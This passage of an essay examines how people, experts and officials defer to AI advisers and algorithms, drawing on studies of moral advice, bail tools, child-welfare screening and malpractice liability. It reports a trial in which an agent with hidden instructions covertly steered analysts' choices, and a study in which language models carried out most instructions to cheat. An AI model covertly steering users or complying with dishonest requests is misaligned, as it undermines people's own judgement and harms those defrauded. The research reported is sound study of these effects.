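Priya should follow the adviser on either view, though with less confidence if she counts her own judgement. But suppose the question is whether to humiliate a child for fun, and she answers questions that easy correctly 99% of the time. If the adviser is still right only 90% of the time, the same calculation puts the probability that it is right here at about 0.08, so she should ignore it. A defender of preemption can reply that the adviser has no authority over easy questions. That may be true, but Priya has to use her own judgement to tell which questions are easy.

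The evidence view suits machines better. A language model usually sounds just as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so its tone gives little warning, and a user who has stopped forming opinions has nothing else to go on. The participants who recoiled from the fortune-telling squirrels had at least kept enough of their own judgement to notice a problem. On this view, Priya should decide before she asks the adviser, because the calculation assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's, which stops being true if she reads its answer before thinking about the question. Few people with a chatbot open are likely to wait that long. Both views also need a figure like the adviser's 90%, but nobody has an answer key from which to calculate it, which is the problem McGrath raises.

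### Artificial moral advisers

Some philosophers have proposed systems to improve people's moral decisions. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe a proposal by Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen for a system that monitors a person's body, state of mind and surroundings, warns of possible bias, and suggests what to do. It might tell a user that she is too tired to judge a colleague fairly. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu developed the idea into an adviser that would work out what the user's own values require, using far more information than she has. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* explains that they modelled it on the "ideal observer", a hypothetical judge, fully informed and impartial, whose approval defines right action. Unlike the traditional ideal observer, theirs adjusts to each user.

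This answers one of the pessimists' complaints, since the user supplies the values and defers only about what follows from them. A woman who cares about animal welfare but has no time to investigate every egg producer would rely on the adviser mostly for facts. The adviser works less well when the user's values are themselves the problem. If a judge gives no weight to a defendant's family, he would get faster and more consistent advice with the same omission. The adviser could correct him only by using values that somebody else had chosen.

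Erler and Müller also worry that a manufacturer might steer users towards its own interests. They suggest certification and a requirement that advisers always justify their recommendations in detail. The requirement would help an expert who audits the system, but the experiments suggest it would do little for ordinary users, because advice shifted people's judgements about as much without a justification as with one.

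Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a different design in 2020, an assistant that would question users about their beliefs, as Socrates did, and leave them to find the answers. It would ask the user what she means by a word such as "fair", whether the facts support her, and whether her conclusion follows from her premises. Asked about the laptop, it might ask whether the uncle has already turned down another one, and whether the owner would accept the same excuse from him. Because the assistant gives no verdict, the user can't defer to it, and she gets the practice that Hills and Howell think she needs.

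Socratic questions can still lead people. An assistant that asks about the uncle's feelings but never about the owner's rent favours one side, and users may find this harder to spot than open advice. If Krügel and colleagues are right that people follow advice to get out of a dilemma, many will also prefer a chatbot that tells them what to do over one that asks questions.

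## Who decides when an expert or official uses an algorithm

Most participants in the experiments on moral advice were members of the public, with no training in the question and nothing at stake. A bail judge or social worker knows the job, has a file to read, and signs the decision. Premise 3 also covers these professionals, so testing it means finding out whether their judgement or the algorithm's output determines the decisions they sign.

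### Nominal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, explains how someone can hold the right to decide without deciding much. In their model, a boss may choose any project she likes, but some projects would be disastrous, and nobody can tell which without investigating. If the boss learns the facts, she picks her favourite. If only her subordinate learns them, she does better to approve his proposal than to choose blindly or do nothing, as long as his interests are close enough to hers. She then has formal authority, while he has real authority because he has the information.

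Suppose the best project is worth B to the boss and she identifies it herself with probability E. The subordinate learns the facts with probability e, and the project he prefers is also her favourite with probability α. Otherwise it is worth nothing to her. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Learning the facts herself is therefore worth B(1 − αe) to her. If the subordinate rarely knows anything, or wants something quite different, this value is close to B and she has good reason to investigate. If e and α are both 0.9, the value falls to 0.19B, and a boss with many other projects may reasonably stop reading the files.

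An algorithm can take the subordinate's place in the model, with α measuring how well the algorithm's target matches what the official cares about. Even a conscientious official who isn't in awe of computers could then end up rubber-stamping its recommendations, because she expects checking them to take more effort than it is worth. The model also implies that an official who can easily get her own information will keep real authority. But she has to guess α, and the hospitals that used predicted spending to find the sickest patients guessed too high.

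### Measuring automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. A pilot who misses a fault because no warning light came on makes an omission error. A doctor makes a commission error if she orders an invasive test because the software recommended it, although the patient's notes show it is unnecessary.

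When a question has a right answer, researchers can compare people's accuracy with and without the tool, or deliberately include some wrong advice and count how often people accept it. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms both with and without software for detecting cancer. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. The group is small, but the result suggests that skill may not protect people from automation bias.

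Someone who follows a tool that is right 95% of the time will sometimes accept a wrong answer, even if they check as much as is sensible, so accepting one isn't always a sign of bias. The comparison with unaided performance shows whether the tool made people's decisions worse.

Many professional decisions have no answer key, so researchers can't count how often people accept a wrong answer. They can instead let a coin decide which of two defensible options the system recommends. The coin contains no information about which option is better, so if people's choices follow it, the system must have influenced them. For options A and B, the size of the influence is

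P(choose A | system favours A) − P(choose A | system favours B).

This is 0 if people ignore the system and 1 if they always follow it. It measures the system's influence on people, but not whether that influence should have been smaller.

### Fifty analysts and a coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial of that assumption. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, and Herdağdelen was on its fellowship programme. The 50 participants were analysts experienced in causal inference (using data to work out what caused what), and they worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running programs.

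Each analyst advised the board of an imaginary farming cooperative about an advisory service that roughly 40% of its members had joined. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, and otherwise drop it. But the board hadn't defined productivity, and the data didn't dictate a method, so the analysts had to make four choices on the way to an estimate. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

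| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | How results changed on farms that joined and farms that didn't | The two groups' results, adjusted for other differences |
| Farms covered | Those that joined | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

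Both options were defensible in each case, and any of these choices could move the estimate several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, bring it up at the right moment and make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its view if the evidence clearly went against that option.

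Although these were analytical choices, some of them involve values. A percentage gain on a smallholding counts as much as the same percentage gain on a large estate if every farm is weighted equally, but less if farms are weighted by production. An analyst who leaves the weighting to the agent lets it decide whose gains count for more, and a hospital does something similar when it buys software that predicts spending.

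The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), breaks this down into 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method and 81% for the farms covered. By the formula for influence, the effect was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way and matched the coin half the time by chance, which adds 14 points and brings the total to 86%.

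Some analysts gave up views they already held. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. The analyst then switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then accepted the agent's recommendation after it argued against two parts of the plan. Another 凤凰网 report, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

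The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation, where a coin flip again decided which side it took. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expanding the service, 54% recommended doing so, against 36% of those whose agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.069). By that stage, analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so there was less left to argue about. But the estimate came from the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Whoever set the agent's leanings would therefore have had considerable authority over the advice, even if the agent had said nothing about the final recommendation.

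### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices without the chat log, 77% repeated arguments the agent had given them, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Average confidence in their conclusions was 71 out of 100 among analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices and 73 among those who had departed from it at least once.

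Professionals similarly misjudge other influences on their decisions. The Transmitter also describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices shown to estate agents and undergraduates. The prices swayed both groups' valuations to the same degree. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it and said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

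Repeating the agent's arguments doesn't show that the analysts deferred to it, since the arguments were honest and may have persuaded them. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which happened. But according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and for 39% of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If the coin had landed the other way, most analysts would apparently have found the opposite case convincing. The agent could therefore have real authority over the analysis even if every analyst weighed its reasons sincerely.

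Their behaviour can be seen more charitably, because in 77% of the decisions the agent spoke before the analyst had taken a side, and many analysts probably had no view by then. Somebody who has no preference between two defensible options loses little by accepting a suggestion. The trial didn't include a confident human colleague, so we don't know whether one would have had the same effect. On everyday moral questions, human and machine advice had about the same influence.

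### How much weight the trial can bear

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration can let researchers choose the analysis with the most striking result, but it is hard to see how that could produce a 72-point effect from coin flips. Late registration is a stronger reason for caution about the 82% figure, which comes from an analysis outside the main plan. KIberblick lists other limits that the researchers acknowledge. The study used a single task with made-up data, the participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' analysis experience.

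Unlike an ordinary agent, this one had instructions to take sides. But ordinary agents aren't neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leanings, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations used it, their analysts might reach similar conclusions and mistake the agreement for independent confirmation, when it came from the biases of a single model.

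Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of these results. The researchers compared the 50 analysts with 11 others who worked without AI. Six of the 11 made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. 凤凰网 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation, and the comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller study, in which 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts completed less, but they more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work.

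Even so, an employer who saw an error rate of 6% next to one of 55% would probably not take the agent away. The analysts who followed the coin most closely may well have produced competent reports. A reviewer checking those reports for mistakes would find none, because both options were defensible, and could not tell that the agent had chosen between them.

### Bail judges in Kentucky

Judges were using much simpler tools long before this trial. Kentucky used a short checklist that sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk. A 2011 law required judges to consider the result and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override that default. Supporters expected such tools to substantially reduce the number of people in jail.

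In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases from before and after the 2011 law. Judges set bail differently once it took effect, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly. That increase didn't last, because judges drifted back towards their earlier habits over the next few years. The checklist therefore lost much of whatever authority it had gained over bail, even though the law hadn't changed.

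Averages like these can hide large differences between judges. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) also used the Kentucky reform. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the reform. The checklist gave the same rating to defendants with the same answers, and the inequality came from the judges' discretion. Judges who keep real authority may therefore use it badly, so not every override should count as a success for moral judgement.

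In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk score. A score rates how risky a defendant is, while a recommendation also suggests what the judge should do. Comparing cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they didn't, Albright found that lenient recommendations made lenient decisions about 40% more common in borderline cases. Judges may therefore ignore the tool when they have a firm view but follow it in cases they find difficult.

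### The trial in Dane County

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. This avoided a problem faced by studies of a new law, which have to separate the law's effects from everything else that changed at the time. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying a deposit. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could also see how often the judge agreed with it without seeing it.

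*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports how many cases fall into each combination of decision and recommendation. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Judge set cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge accepted a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
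| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation in three-quarters of the cases where he saw it, but he would have agreed in most of those cases without seeing it. Showing it to him raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The equivalent rise for the analysts was 36 points, from the 50% expected by chance to 86%. When the judge and the tool disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, and he rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail even when he saw them.

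According to The Good Men Project, these data are interim, and a single judge held all the hearings over 30 months. The differences within Kentucky suggest that another judge might have followed the tool more closely. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the wider research, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

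A small average effect could still decide the outcome for particular defendants. The Associated Press (2019) described a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them over a violent fight with his fiancée, and a missed court date. After hearing from his lawyer and the prosecutor, the court commissioner said the decision was close and that he would go along with the Public Safety Assessment, so the man went home without paying. The report doesn't show whether the score outweighed an opposing reason or only broke a tie. If it broke a tie, the commissioner had already exercised moral judgement and found that it didn't settle the case.

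### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which searches county records on everyone connected with a report. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely each is to be reported again, converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20, and shows the highest. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

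After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed wrong information into some of the scores, for example by recording past events as zero. The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the score each worker saw with the one the tool should have shown, an experiment researchers couldn't ethically have planned. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those over which workers had no discretion.

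The tool changed which reports the workers investigated, although they investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after it arrived. Among cases that would properly have counted as mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Yet the workers investigated only 66% of the cases shown on screen as mandatory, even though they had to ask a supervisor to turn one down.

The workers often spotted scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30% when that score was correct or too high, but almost 60% when it was too low. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated these reports alike. They also investigated cases that deserved a mandatory label at about the same rate whether the displayed score was high or low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the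 range. When a report carried a mandatory label by mistake, they investigated it 57% of the time, which is lower than 66% but still more than half.

The workers had listened to the caller and could open the records themselves, so a family's history could alarm them even when the tool had counted it as zero, whether or not they realised the score was faulty. Independent information has this effect in Aghion and Tirole's model. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who had always had a score on the screen, might not read the records so well.

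*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool. Teams of child-welfare workers in Colorado discussed each report before deciding whether to investigate, and saw an algorithm's risk score for only some of them. When teams saw scores, they did not simply shift their investigations towards the high-scoring children. Notes from their discussions suggest that they used the score as one piece of background and gave more attention to other details of the report. Children whose reports came with a score later had fewer hospital visits for injuries, so the tool seems to have helped even though the teams did not simply follow its scores.

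### Why the analysts followed and the officials often didn't

The most important difference is probably that the officials had independent information. A screener hears the caller's voice and a judge hears two lawyers disagree, and the score includes neither. The cooperative's analysts had the background documents and could in principle have examined everything themselves. But they were new to farming, and much of what they learned about the data came from work the agent was doing. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officials began with a high E, while the analysts had to build one when an informed subordinate was already making proposals.

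Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review links time pressure and complicated tasks to automation bias. But more time helps people avoid that bias only if they use it to form their own view. Bail hearings commonly last a few minutes, which may be enough for a judge who has set bail thousands of times to form one. The analysts typically spent more than an hour on their task, but an analyst can spend that time improving code for a method that the agent picked.

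People also have to see an error before they can correct it. A screener can notice that a family with a long history of reports has a low score. The analysts had no such mismatch to notice, because neither yield per hectare nor yield per unit of cost is a mistake. The errors officials catch may also be the ones they are inclined to look for. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study in Maryland, where judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

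The two kinds of tool also communicate differently. The Public Safety Assessment gives the judge numbers and a recommendation, and the Allegheny tool gives a score with no explanation. Neither gives an official who disagrees an argument for changing her mind. The agent gave the analysts arguments, answered their objections and provided sentences they could use in a report. This plausibly explains the agent's greater influence, but the trial doesn't establish it, because no analyst had an agent that stated its preference without arguing. In the experiments with everyday dilemmas, a recommendation without reasons influenced people about as much as one with good reasons.

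The settings differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing one trial of analysts with a few studies of courts and hotlines can't show which differences matter. The comparison does show that premise 3 is too broad for professionals. Judges and screeners used risk scores as one consideration among several, and judges sometimes went back to ignoring them. The analysts had nominal authority over choices that a coin flip had largely determined. A bail judge whose system read the whole file and drafted a reasoned ruling would be closer to the analysts' position, though the judge would still have heard the lawyers.

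A judge who releases a defendant, whether against a score or because of one, may also have to explain himself if the defendant hurts somebody. The cooperative didn't exist, so no farmer would suffer from a bad recommendation and nobody would hold the analyst to account.

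## How liability and delegation shift responsibility

Unlike the analysts who advised an imaginary cooperative, a doctor can end up in court over a decision. This gives her a reason to follow an algorithm largely regardless of whether it is right, because "I did what the system recommended" may be a safer defence than "I thought I knew better". If other professionals and their employers reason the same way, premise 3 of the displacement argument could hold for institutions even where nobody in them has a high opinion of the software.

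### The radiologist who missed a bleed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how a jury might treat a radiologist who disagreed with an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which was published in NEJM AI. More than 1,300 members of the public played jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers kept the mistake in each case the same and varied what they told participants about AI.

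In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the story didn't mention AI, compared with 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when the system had found it. For the chest case, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged a lung cancer that the radiologist missed, again a higher share than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

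Telling jurors how often the system makes mistakes helped the radiologists. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, learning what share of the AI's all-clear results were wrong cut support for the plaintiff from a half to a third. Learning the system's error rates also made jurors more sympathetic to a radiologist who had contradicted it. Bernstein suspects that without this information, people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

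The jurors had some reason for their judgement, because a flag shows that the bleed could be found and gives the radiologist a reason to look again. But jurors in a lawsuit see only a flag that turned out to be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 scans contain a bleed, and that a system flags 95 of those along with 495 healthy scans. A radiologist who dismissed every flag without looking would be right on 84% of the flagged scans. No jury hears about those 495 scans, because the healthy patients have no reason to sue her.

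A radiologist who knows this may order another scan to protect herself. The formula for the bail judge applies to her too. A follow-up is worthwhile if the probability of a bleed is above C1/(C1 + C2), where C1 is the loss from an unnecessary scan and C2 the loss from a missed bleed. If these are 1 and 49 for the patient, the threshold is 2%. The radiologist doesn't pay for the scan or undergo it, so her own C1 might be only 0.1, while a lawsuit could make her C2 as large as the patient's. Her threshold is then about 0.2%. If the AI flags a scan and she puts the chance of a bleed at 1%, ordering the follow-up is better for her but worse for the patient.

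A radiologist who acts on an algorithm's flag while still thinking the scan is clear isn't deferring to it. The algorithm has gained authority over what happens to the patient without changing anyone's mind. Premise 3 refers to deference, so it misdescribes her, although an outsider who counted how often radiologists acted on flags couldn't distinguish her from a colleague who believed every flag.

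### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Both radiologists in Bernstein's experiment had missed something. Testing whether following a bad recommendation protects a doctor requires a case in which the recommendation itself causes the harm. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) uses a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system advises her doctor to give either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

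Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. The average ratings were:

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
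|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose and gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose and gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose, because their patients suffered the same harm. In the 2020 experiment, doctors scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had advised against the dose they gave, whether it was the standard dose or the unusual one. By 2023 both American differences had shrunk to 0.42. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the later experiment used a different survey company and slightly different wording, so the drop is weak evidence of a trend. In Germany the differences ranged from 0.07 to 0.76, and chance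 could explain some of them.

Tobia and colleagues point out that the advice was bad in the cases where doctors accepted it and good in the cases where they rejected it. A doctor may therefore get less blame for following an AI's bad advice than for overriding its good advice. This difference was clearest when the AI recommended standard care. When it recommended the unusual dose, both teams treated the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice as roughly equivalent. So the pressure to comply is probably strongest when the AI recommends ordinary practice, and a doctor who rejects the advice then also has to explain why she departed from what her profession normally does.

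These were short stories, and the participants didn't hear rival experts or argue with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, though guesses about what a jury would do influence the settlements. Bettelheim reports that there are still few legal precedents. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients, and it wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and publish performance data. A shield might make the asymmetry worse. If it covers only harm that an AI product causes, it would protect a doctor who acted on a false alarm but wouldn't change the liability of a doctor who dismissed a true one.

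### Giving a machine a goal instead of an order

Following an algorithm can protect people from blame by others, and giving one instructions may also protect them from blaming themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to let a simple program report for them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the program.

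| Method | What the participant decided | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Which number to report each time | 95% |
| Rules | What the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train the program on | About 50% |
| Goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat by rule, a participant had to write an instruction such as "if the roll is 1, report 6". A participant using the dial could turn it towards profit, and the program would generate the false reports. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did were honest at almost the same rates. The dial may exaggerate the difference in honesty a little, because it had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest. But the main findings held when Köbis and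 colleagues looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

Institutions mostly give instructions as goals. An executive who would never tell a clerk to stop paying for a sick pensioner's care might comfortably approve a target for shorter stays. Software or a frightened middle manager can then determine whose care is cut short.

Human subordinates may also refuse to cheat. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. Requests to cheat were not clearly more common for machines than for humans. Across this experiment and a similar one on evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out about 60% to 95%.

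Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now obsolete, and they cheated much less when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. The figures are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The human refusals are more instructive. An organisation that replaces its clerks with software loses the people who would have refused to cheat, and it may not notice the loss because refusing was never part of their job description.

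### Who hands over a moral decision

The people who told Dietvorst and Bartels that they disliked the idea of an insurer using algorithms for moral decisions were imagining themselves as customers. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) made 5,639 people the deciders. Participants could let a $5 donation go to a charity that would give one child a mosquito net, or actively switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A to seven children. Both charities prevent deaths. Participants could also delegate the choice, in which case they would never learn the outcome. Half could delegate to another participant, and half to an AI about which they learned nothing more.

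In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated the decision to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Most people kept the decision in both experiments. Those who found the decision difficult delegated more often, so they probably didn't delegate merely out of boredom.

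People gave different reasons for delegating to an AI than to a human. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would make a better decision, compared with one of the 27 people who chose a human. Wanting to hand over responsibility was a more common reason for choosing a human (44%) than for choosing the AI (19%). One could reasonably take these answers at face value and conclude that people trust AI more than a random stranger.

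Hüholt and Szech suspect that there is some self-deception involved. In the second experiment, only some participants' decisions could lead to a real donation. Delegation to the AI was more common when the donation was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), while delegation to a human was less common (15.9% against 20.7%). Participants also rated AI's ability to make such decisions on a five-point scale. Among those who could delegate to it, the average was 2.81 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it wasn't. Among those whose delegate was human, it was 2.47 either way. A real donation tells people nothing about how good an AI is, so the rise looks like an excuse for avoiding an unpleasant choice. (The AI was in fact a neural network that the researchers had trained to imitate participants who decided for themselves.)

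The result suggests that human supervisors may have a motive for believing that the system they oversee works well, although a difference of 0.18 on a five-point scale is small, and choosing between two excellent charities is very different from deciding whether to jail someone. Participants also reported feeling less responsible after delegating, and the drop was larger when they had delegated to the AI. But the people who delegated may have been those who already felt less responsible, so the experiment can't show that delegating caused the feeling.

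### Blame for a machine's mistakes

Feeling less responsible is different from being less responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This account fits ordinary objects well. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame because he knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

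A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The owner followed the manual. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the behaviour, because the lift had changed its own settings. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of its normal operation. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

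The usual reply is that designers and managers remain answerable because they decided to build and use the machine, even if they didn't foresee the particular mistake. A hospital that buys a system knowing that it misses one cancer in fifty is responsible for accepting that rate, for checking that it hasn't got worse, and for what happens to the patients it misses. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but for institutions it seems to be the main one. Some philosophers go further and argue that too many people are usually responsible for harm from AI, and that each can blame the others.

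Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that "responsibility" covers four things, any of which can be missing without the others. There may be nobody who deserves blame for a harm. The people involved may be unable to explain their actions to each other, or officials may be unable to explain theirs to the public. The people who build and run a system may never accept that preventing harm is their job. Making a company pay compensation would help the victims but wouldn't give them an explanation.

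Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails, whereas Matthias worries that nobody will be. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver, a human operator in a *moral crumple zone* protects an automated system by taking the blame, despite having little control over the system. Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a valve had stuck open, the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had tolerated a faulty filter for weeks. The operators did make mistakes, largely because their instruments misled them.

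In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had reportedly been streaming a television programme, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job in which a person sits for hours with nothing to do but watch and must then react within seconds.

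Doctors may be in a similar position. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it, or the regulators. People seem to blame whoever is nominally in charge, even when the real authority has moved elsewhere. The person who signs therefore has good reason to choose the option that would be easier to defend after an accident, which will often be the AI's recommendation.

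### An insurer's predicted discharge dates

An employer can discourage departures from an algorithm more directly, by punishing them. This is one of the allegations in a lawsuit that the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, brought against UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, in Minnesota in November 2023. Both men had Medicare Advantage plans, privately run versions of the public insurance for older Americans. These plans can pay for post-acute care, such as several weeks in a nursing home after a hospital stay. A UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth had a tool, nH Predict, that estimated how long each patient would need this care by comparing them with earlier patients.

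The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary, and that it disciplined or fired employees who deviated from the estimates. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide coverage. It says the tool helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

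The complaint also alleges that the tool has an error rate of over 90%, because patients who appeal nearly always win, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which at least 18 would succeed, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. The patients who appeal may have the strongest cases, or they may just have a relative to pursue the appeal and enough money to keep paying the nursing home while they wait. If the figures are roughly right, though, the company could save a lot of money from mistaken refusals that nobody challenges.

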